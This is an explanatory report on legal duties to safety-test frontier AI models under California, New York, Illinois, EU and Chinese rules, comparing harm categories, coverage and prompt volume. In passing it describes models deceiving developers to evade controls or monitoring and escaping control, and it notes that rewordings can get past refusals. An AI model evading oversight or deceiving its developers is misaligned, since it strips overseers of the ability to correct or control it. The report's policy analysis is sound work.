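# Safety Testing Requirements for Frontier AI Models in Law: Harm Categories, Coverage and Number of Prompts

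## What does a legal duty to safety-test an AI model consist of?

A duty to safety-test an AI model requires a company to find out, usually before release, whether the model can cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Such duties are new. The companies that build the most capable models began publishing their own promises about testing in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Legislatures have since begun to write parts of those promises into law. The requirements range from simply bringing in an outsider to using a fixed number of test questions, and these differences affect much of what a test can find.

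Most of these laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to write, program, answer questions and so on) trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the state puts stricter duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The European Union's threshold is 10^25, which covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers seldom publish the number of operations, so these counts are rough. The number is also only a proxy for danger, so the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as risky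 enough to fall under the same duties.

### What happens in a model test

A model test examines what the model itself does when someone gives it prompts or tasks. A prompt is any input, such as a question, an instruction, a picture, or a long assignment with files and software tools attached. A grader scores the model's output by a rule that the testers wrote beforehand. The grader may be a specialist, a script that compares the output with an answer key, or another AI model. The testers then add up the results. If they send 400 prompts and the graders mark 12 of the replies as harmful, the model's harmful-reply rate is 3%.

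The percentage depends partly on judgement, because some replies open with a refusal and then give half the recipe anyway, and the grading rule has to classify them. Model output is also usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Testers therefore often run each prompt several times, and prompt volume depends on both the number of distinct prompts and the number of runs of each. Four hundred prompts run once and forty prompts run ten times both yield 400 replies, but the forty prompts cover far fewer ways of asking.

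A refusal test checks whether a model declines harmful requests. For example, testers might write several hundred requests for help making a nerve agent, some blunt and others presented as fiction or chemistry homework. Graders then mark each reply as a refusal or an answer. A large test costs little because the prompts are short and the grading is quick.

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous. METR describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could help with biological weapons. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered the questions in LAB-Bench, an open collection of biology research problems. In other capability tests, biologists design long questions, and the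 model's answers are compared with those of experts. Capability tests take time and specialists, so they tend to have few tasks, each of them long.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model. A model that refuses every harmful request in testing may still contain dangerous knowledge, and someone may later find a wording that gets past the refusals, or steal the model and train it to stop refusing. A model that refuses every task in a capability test will score zero, whatever its actual capabilities. Testers deal with this through elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, for example by testing a version without refusal training. Seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared contain a commitment to elicitation.

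Companies do not always distinguish whether a model will give dangerous information from whether it can. In Microsoft's framework, which METR excerpts, a model counts as low-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "does not respond" to queries about such attacks or if it responds with information that is already public. A model can therefore get the lowest rating because it refuses to answer or because it has only public information to give. These are very different reasons to consider a model safe, and a law that merely requires a "test" allows either.

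### Model tests and compliance audits

A compliance audit is an outside check on whether the developer followed the law or its own published rules. It need not include a model test. Suppose a developer's frontier AI framework (the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks) commits it to testing every new model for help with cyberattacks. An auditor can ask for the records, confirm that the tests took place on the promised dates, interview the staff who ran them and sign the report without entering a prompt. Under California's SB 53, as Kodama and Chen note, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to one million dollars per violation. But the audit can be no more demanding than the rules it checks against, so a developer whose framework requires little can easily pass.

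*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to mean rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and ongoing evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an audit could well include model tests.

The loose vocabulary causes confusion about whether the law requires testing a model with prompts or reviewing a developer's paperwork. CSIS lists the new Illinois statute, SB 315, among the texts that make third-party evaluation a binding obligation, in a passage about experts who test a model's performance and vulnerabilities. Tam, in *United States*, a survey of the new rules for a law firm's blog, describes the Illinois duty as an annual independent compliance audit.

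### The seven parts of a testing duty

Suppose a legislature enacts only this sentence: "The developer shall have its model tested for safety by a third party." To carry out this duty, somebody would have to settle seven matters, hardly any of which the sentence addresses.

1. Who tests. A third party is anyone except the developer, so a specialist laboratory qualifies and so does a general consultancy with no biologist on its staff. The clause sets no bar for skill or independence. People disagree about whom to trust with the job. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who led a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", as CSIS recounts. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose views appear in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, argues that outside testers also fall short, because they lack the capacity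 and the security clearances to replace a government review.

2. Which model version, and with what access. "Its model" could mean a half-trained version, the finished model without safeguards, or the public chatbot with all its filters on. Developers also go on changing models after release, and the clause is silent on whether a changed model needs a new test. Access runs from a public chat window to the model's internal workings. The EU's Code of Practice, in Kodama and Chen's summary, calls for "adequate" access, which may include a minimally guarded version, and recommends at least twenty business days with the model before release.

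3. For which harms. "Safety" covers everything from nerve agents to bad medical advice. A harm category is a kind of harm that a law or test names, and the clause names none. Where bills do name harms, the lists diverge. One from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes, reaches from loss of control over the AI system to the erosion of civil liberties and of competition.

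4. How widely. Coverage is the share of relevant harms, languages, media, attack methods and uses that a test examines. Even within one harm category it can be tiny. A set of English questions about one pathogen is a biological-weapons test of a sort, and it reveals nothing about other pathogens, about requests in Arabic, or about a user who uploads a photograph of laboratory equipment and asks what to do next.

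5. With how many prompts. Ten would satisfy the clause. So would one.

6. Against what pass mark. The clause obliges the developer to have the model tested, and a model that does terribly has still had its test. For a refusal test the pass mark is naturally a rate, such as the largest tolerable share of harmful replies. For a capability test a high score is the bad news, and the mark is a level of ability above which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Companies mostly describe that level in words. Anthropic's policy, for instance, set one such threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction. METR finds that xAI and Magic lean much more heavily on numerical benchmarks.

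7. With what consequence. A bad result might lead to publication, a duty to fix the fault, a ban on release, a fine, or nothing. Under the clause it leads to nothing. The only breach is to skip the test.

Two developers could comply with this clause through very different testing. One might give virologists and security specialists a month with a version of its model without safeguards, while another might pay a consultant to type ten questions into the public chatbot the afternoon before launch.

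Real wording can come close to the invented sentence. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. This wording sets a deadline but does not separate auditing from testing, since an auditor who monitors model safety might do either. Because the accord is not a statute, the companies and the administration can still settle the remaining details between themselves, but a court applying the same words as law would have little guidance.

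By contrast, the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would settle more of the seven parts. According to MeriTalk, the National Security Agency would review a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, with access to the model and to information about its training and earlier safety tests. The review would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk mentions no number of prompts and no pass mark. The Commerce Department would write regulations under the bill, and these would be an obvious place to set both.

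### Precise rules and open-ended standards

A legislature can fill in each of the seven parts in two ways. A precise rule fixes in advance what the developer must do. An open-ended standard asks for what is reasonable or adequate and leaves the judgement for later, to a regulator, an auditor or a court. (A technical standard is something else, a specification from a standards body, and it may well consist of precise rules.)

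A precise version of the invented clause, with made-up numbers, might read: "In the thirty days before release, a laboratory with a state licence shall put 1,000 distinct prompts about biological weapons to the release version of the model, half in English and half in Spanish, five times each. If more than 50 of the 5,000 replies give usable help, the developer shall not release the model." An open-ended version might read: "A qualified independent evaluator shall carry out adequate testing for catastrophic risk, and the developer shall respond reasonably to the results."

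Under the precise version, a developer knows beforehand what it has to do, and so does anyone who wants to check. The developer also knows that it won't be asked about Arabic or cyberattacks, which that version leaves out. The open-ended version covers both in principle, but the developer learns what "adequate" meant only when someone with authority disagrees with it. Even the precise version requires some judgement, because a grader has to decide what counts as "usable help".

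Most laws mix precise rules with open-ended standards. SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but requires a "reasonable" internal process for staff who want to raise concerns. For the testing itself, drafters often prefer open-ended standards, arguing that methods go out of date faster than statutes. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, for this reason. According to Fathom, the bill holds developers and their verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and does not write any single testing method into law. Competing verifiers would choose their own methods, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

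Even an open-ended standard gives a regulator something to enforce, because an official can find ten prompts inadequate. The invented clause sets no standard for prompts, coverage or access, so whoever draws up the testing contract decides them. That is likely to be the developer, who picks and pays the tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. A law that doesn't address those points leaves that influence in place.

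### The main legal texts

As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is in force and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. A Chinese technical standard specifies numbers of test questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three proposals in the US Congress, none of them yet law. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would test models themselves. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead rely on government-licensed outside assessors, called independent verification organisations.

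## Do the American laws in force require an outside test, or only an audit?

None of the three states with a frontier AI law requires a developer to let an outsider test its model. Illinois comes closest by requiring a compliance audit every year from 2028. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act. In California and New York, a large developer only has to report how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and it may lawfully report that they took no part. California has also passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

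### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required a yearly third-party audit of the developer's compliance with the bill, though not of the model's behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

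SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, drops the ban on release and the duty to keep repeatable test records. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies mainly on the developer's own frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. These include defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and using third parties to assess those risks and judge whether its safeguards work.

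The word "approaches" gives the developer a lot of discretion. "We hire outside testers when our own staff lack the expertise" would describe an approach to using third parties, and arguably so would "we rely on our own staff". A developer that promises an outside test of every new model has to keep the promise, because the law requires it to comply with its own framework. It can withdraw the promise by changing the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

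SB 53 does not expressly require the developer itself to test a model either. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. An assessment could be a month of laboratory trials or, if the framework allows it, a memo arguing that the new model is no more capable than the last one. Developers below the revenue threshold do not have to summarise any assessment and must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and supported languages.

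The reporting requirement sets few rules for testing. For example, a developer must list every language its model supports, but it may assess the model in English only and need not mention this in the summary. In its findings at the head of the statute, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections set no common format for reporting a test.

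Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give outside testers early access without first publishing a transparency report.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further than the enacted law. A California State Assembly committee analysis of July 2025 describes a requirement for annual third-party audits from 2030, a date the committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined a draft in late August that still contained the audit requirement, in section 22757.14. In the enacted law, section 22757.14 instead covers the state Department of Technology's recommendations for updating definitions such as "frontier model".

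*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the missing audit as a serious weakness. It cites the report of the expert group that advised California on frontier AI policy, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary to validate companies' claims. The critique argues that without such verification, the state risks enforcing SB 53 only against fairly egregious breaches. The concern is reasonable, because California otherwise has to learn of a breach from the developer's publications, an employee who comes forward or an accident. The audit in the July draft, which was later removed, would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but no version of it would have tested a model with an independent set of questions.

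### New York: an audit that did not survive

New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it a few months later. The amending bill, S 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), a legislative tracker page, records that the governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, so the 2025 wording is out of date.

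The new article follows SB 53 closely, with the same ten framework topics, the same transparency report and the same line about the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. It does not require an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the initial proposal and earlier drafts included a third-party audit, which the final law omits. Under the section on violations, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, but the section does not list a missing audit.

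New York's law differs from California's SB 53 in two ways that bear on testing. First, a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A regulator could use those words to reject a framework that has only one vague sentence on outside testers. Second, New York's regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, may make any rules it needs to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

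This power probably does not extend to ordering an outside model test, since the Act contains no testing duty for such a rule to implement. A disclosure rule looks much easier to defend. The office could, for instance, require every transparency report to state how many distinct prompts the developer used for each harm category, in which languages, and how many times it ran each prompt. The developer would still choose those numbers but would have to publish them.

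### Illinois: what the annual audit covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Law firms' summaries differ on what is audited, much as those of CSIS and Tam do. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refer to third-party audits of AI models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe an audit of the developer's compliance.

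The statute supports Latham & Watkins and Skadden. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to retain a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, section 10, imposes duties similar to those in California and New York law. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, and publish a transparency report with each new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 10 also limits what the developer may redact from published documents. The auditor checks whether the developer met these requirements.

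The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must be audited every year, regardless of when it releases models. A model released in February 2028 could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor reviewed its test records, and the developer might have replaced it by then.

**Who may audit.** The third party must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. On a literal reading, an accounting firm that once engaged such a specialist could claim to qualify, and the Act does not expressly require a specialist to work on the audit itself. However, the audit report must list the personnel involved, so readers can check whether a specialist took part.

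**Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer surely count, but a large consulting contract is harder to classify. The Act also does not require developers to change auditors after a number of years, so an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

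The third party must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the Illinois General Assembly did not define. It comes from financial auditing, where it refers to professional rules on how to plan an audit, gather sufficient evidence, remain independent and report an opinion. Such rules can help an auditor decide how many of a developer's test records to sample, but not how many prompts a test for biological weapons needs. It is also unclear whether accepted standards exist for auditing an AI developer.

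**Access.** The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for its task, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10. If the developer deviated materially, the report must describe and explain the deviations and give any recommendations for improving compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Finally, it must describe the audit's methodology and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

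Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency. These officials can also get access to the report on request, but again "with redactions". The developer keeps the unredacted copy and must retain it for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years.

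Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. In 2028 the developer falls behind schedule and has its own staff run the test instead. The auditor reads the framework, asks for the contract with the biologists and finds there is none. It reports a material deviation, gives the developer's reasons and recommends booking outside testers earlier. The developer publishes all this, and the Attorney General can then decide whether to sue the developer for breaking its framework. The process works well for catching a broken promise, but the auditor has little to check if the framework contains few commitments.

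### Can the Illinois auditor be made to prompt a model?

SB 315 does not require the auditor to prompt a model. It also does not require the audit report to include test results, the rate of harmful replies or a finding on whether the model is dangerous. However, a few passages could support an auditor who wanted to do more than the Act requires.

The best ground for arguing that the audit requires an outside test is the ban on materially false statements, which is in section 10 and so falls within the audit. If a developer announces that its model gives no expert-level help with chemical weapons, an auditor might reasonably want to test the model before certifying that the developer made no false statement. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and an auditor can usually judge that from the developer's own test records.

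The right of access is less promising. An auditor could argue that the "materials" it needs include a running model, but the only materials the Act names are documents, and the security measures it allows, such as limits on note-taking and copying, suit someone reading files. The first audits begin in 2028, so nobody has yet had reason to make this argument in court.

Section 17 of the Act, on overlap between state and federal law, lets a developer meet the Illinois requirements by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting. The section only describes which federal laws count as equivalent and places no duty on the auditor in Illinois, but its wording is the most suggestive in the Act. An audit of a risk assessment sounds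 closer to the substance of the testing than an audit of compliance does, so one could infer that the legislature expected the Illinois auditor to look at whether the tests were any good.

An auditor may run prompts if the developer agrees, or if the framework calls for outside tests and the developer hires one firm for both jobs. Illinois also requires developers to publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier for outsiders to compare different models' reported results, but developers decide whether the summaries contain enough detail to do so.

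### California's two laws on auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which both concern the supply of qualified outsiders, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), but its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone who develops or operates an AI model to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessment of AI risks. An earlier release from his office accurately called the framework "voluntary".

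By 1 January 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. At a minimum it has to consider whether an applicant

- can assess the risks that a model in operation poses, and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

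An applicant must also submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The verifier therefore makes the initial choice of method, and with it the number of prompts. The agency can refuse to designate an applicant, and it must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example where an IVO fails to follow appropriate standards or misrepresents facts in its reports. As in Illinois, the assessed company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods.

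These criteria come closer to model testing than anything in the three frontier laws, because they concern skill at assessing a model's risks. The law's definition of an audit, however, moved away from model testing during drafting. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft in which a "covered audit" meant either an audit of an AI system or model for compliance with state law, or an assessment of the system or model against an "advanced safety standard". In the enacted text, a "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, rather than the model itself.

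The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But an IVO can register without auditing anyone's legal compliance. The most likely reading is that a laboratory that only tests models can seek the designation, but the agency will have to settle this in its criteria.

AB 1405 regulates auditors whether or not they seek that designation. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. It may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit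 followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

The digest sets out no method for testing a model. It exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the reporting and independence rules, which suggests that legislators expected accounting firms to do some of this work. If "covered AI audit" has the same meaning here as in SB 813, a laboratory that tests models but doesn't review a company's controls might not have to register.

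Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". The timetable is slower than that. Illinois's audits begin on the day California's criteria for verifiers are due, a year before California's registry has to open.

### The laws against the seven parts of a testing duty

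The table shows how each of the five statutes treats the seven parts. "Fixed" means the statute specifies the part, "delegated" means it mentions the part but leaves the decision to someone else, and "silent" means it does neither.

| Part of the duty | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Delegated to the developer, which must report how far outsiders took part | Tests: delegated to the developer. Audit: fixed, with rules on competence and payment | Delegated to a state agency, which sets criteria for verifiers |
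| Which version, with what access | Version: delegated to the developer, which decides when a changed model needs a new report. Access: silent | Version: delegated in the same way. Auditor's access: fixed for "materials", silent on the model | Version: fixed loosely, as a model "in operation". Access: silent |
| Which harms | Fixed, by the definition of catastrophic risk | Fixed, by the same definition | Silent |
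| How widely | Silent | Silent | Delegated to the verifier, which proposes its own methods |
| How many prompts | Silent | Silent | Delegated to the verifier, as part of its methods |
| Pass mark | Tests: delegated to the developer, which sets its own thresholds | Tests: delegated in the same way. Audit: fixed, as substantial compliance | Silent |
| Consequence of a bad result | Delegated to the developer, whose framework covers safeguards and release decisions | Tests: delegated in the same way. Audit: publication fixed, repair silent | Silent |

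The three frontier laws specify the harm categories through a shared definition of catastrophic risk, but none specifies coverage or the number of prompts. A developer could run a very small test and still comply with all three, as long as its framework promised nothing larger and it described the test truthfully. It would have to publish the framework and a summary of the results, so embarrassment might deter it, but only if readers could tell from the summary that the test was small.

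The assessment described in the entries for SB 813 is voluntary, so those entries make the law look stronger than it is. The law gives companies one modest reason to agree to an assessment. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

### Voluntary tests and the White House accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, runs outside tests on unreleased models that companies choose to share. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on subjects that included biology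 and cyberattacks. No state law requires such tests. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to hold back a release.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and it is less specific than the Illinois audit requirement. As CNA reported it, the accord commits the six companies to an external auditor but sets no rules on the auditor's competence, its access to the models or the publication of its findings. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors in place a year before Illinois requires any.

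## Which harms do the laws name, and which do they leave open?

American frontier AI laws name a few ways a model could cause a disaster. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks and tells developers to look for others. China's standard lists 31 kinds of problem content, from incitement to separatism to the disclosure of trade secrets. These lists overlap only in part, so a developer could test for everything in the American definition without asking its model about discrimination, or for everything on the Chinese list without asking about a virus.

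### The American definition of catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois share one definition. In SB 53, whose definitions the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

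- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's statute repeat this almost word for word.

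A harm must be large enough and happen in one of the listed ways, so many serious harms are left out. If a chatbot gives sixty people fatal medical advice in sixty separate conversations, the deaths don't come from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list. If fraudsters use a model to write scam emails that cost their victims $2 billion in total, the losses come from thousands of incidents, and humans direct the fraud throughout. Other laws may well apply, but the developer doesn't have to assess these harms as catastrophic risks.

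The wording on cyberattacks leaves a less obvious gap, because on a literal reading it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang has a model write malicious code for an attack on a hospital network but directs every step itself, that wording doesn't apply. The weapons entry doesn't cover the attack either, because it mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On that reading, a developer could test whether its model can carry out a cyberattack alone and never test how much it helps a human hacker.

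The definition also excludes three kinds of risk. Two have little effect on testing: lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The third is risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model, whatever its size). A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer if a textbook contains similar information, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

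This exclusion gives testers extra work, because they have to find out what a person could learn without an AI model. It also leaves open the difficult question of whether it covers a working plan that a model assembles from facts in thirty published papers. The plan may not have been public in a substantially similar form, even though every fact in it was.

### How the definition has changed

Earlier bills defined the covered harms differently. According to CSIS, SB 1047 covered mass casualties from weapons, other mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and grave harm to public safety and security. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, New York's original RAISE Act covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. It listed harms from weapons and from crimes that a model commits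 with limited human intervention, but not from a model evading control. The 2026 amendment aligned New York's law with California's.

Two federal proposals keep the same thresholds but change the list of harms. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026). The other is a draft by Anthropic, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes, based on a Politico report of 16 October 2026.

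| | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with the same weapons or a cyber weapon | Biological weapons only |
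| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Without meaningful human oversight, or through help with a cyber weapon | Cyberattacks, with no condition about oversight reported |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model | Only without meaningful human oversight | Same | Not on the reported list |
| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Same | Evading the developer's controls |

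The FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap for attacks that humans direct by adding cyber weapons. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available", which changes what a tester compares the model's answers with, from the answers of specialists to what a search of books and websites turns up. A model that coaches a beginner through textbook methods might count as expert-level and still offer nothing that isn't public. The state laws require both comparisons, since they also exclude public information.

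The FRONTIER Act also widens the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report. Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The bill drops that condition for both. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured nobody, the incident would count under the bill, but under the state laws it would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

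Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act counts a fall in share prices as property damage, and Gluck lists the same rule for California. Without this rule, a single day's fall in share prices could take an incident's property damage past $1 billion.

In Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and "imminent". A capability test can show that a model would be useful to an attacker, but not that an attack is about to happen. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but to identify one they would need evidence from outside the test or a very loose reading of "imminent". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

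### The EU's four risks and the search for others

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that rely on the models. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

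The Code of Practice makes this more concrete by specifying four risks that every signatory must assess. Kodama and Chen list them as

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

The cyber category includes help for human attackers, which the state laws leave out. The harmful manipulation category covers using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. The American definition has no equivalent category.

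Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list the risks that could arise from the model, based on the broad types of harm in the Act and what they know about this model and similar ones. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. For every risk they identify, they develop scenarios of how the harm could happen.

This open-ended search helps explain why two summaries of the Code differ. CSIS says the Code covers violations of fundamental rights, which are not among the four risks that Kodama and Chen list. A signatory has to consider harm to rights in its search, but it doesn't have to conclude that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

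Europe also sets a much lower threshold for reporting actual harm. A signatory must report within ten days a serious incident that involves the death of one person.

### China's list of 31 risks

China's list appears in Appendix A of GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard mainly concerns AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and its list reflects that purpose. The 31 risks fall into five groups:

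| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates socialist core values | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power; promotion of terrorism; pornography; false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health; defamation; invasion of privacy |
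| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user |

The last group concerns services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information or critical infrastructure, where even an unhelpful answer can count as a safety risk. Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, for example "other types of discriminatory content".

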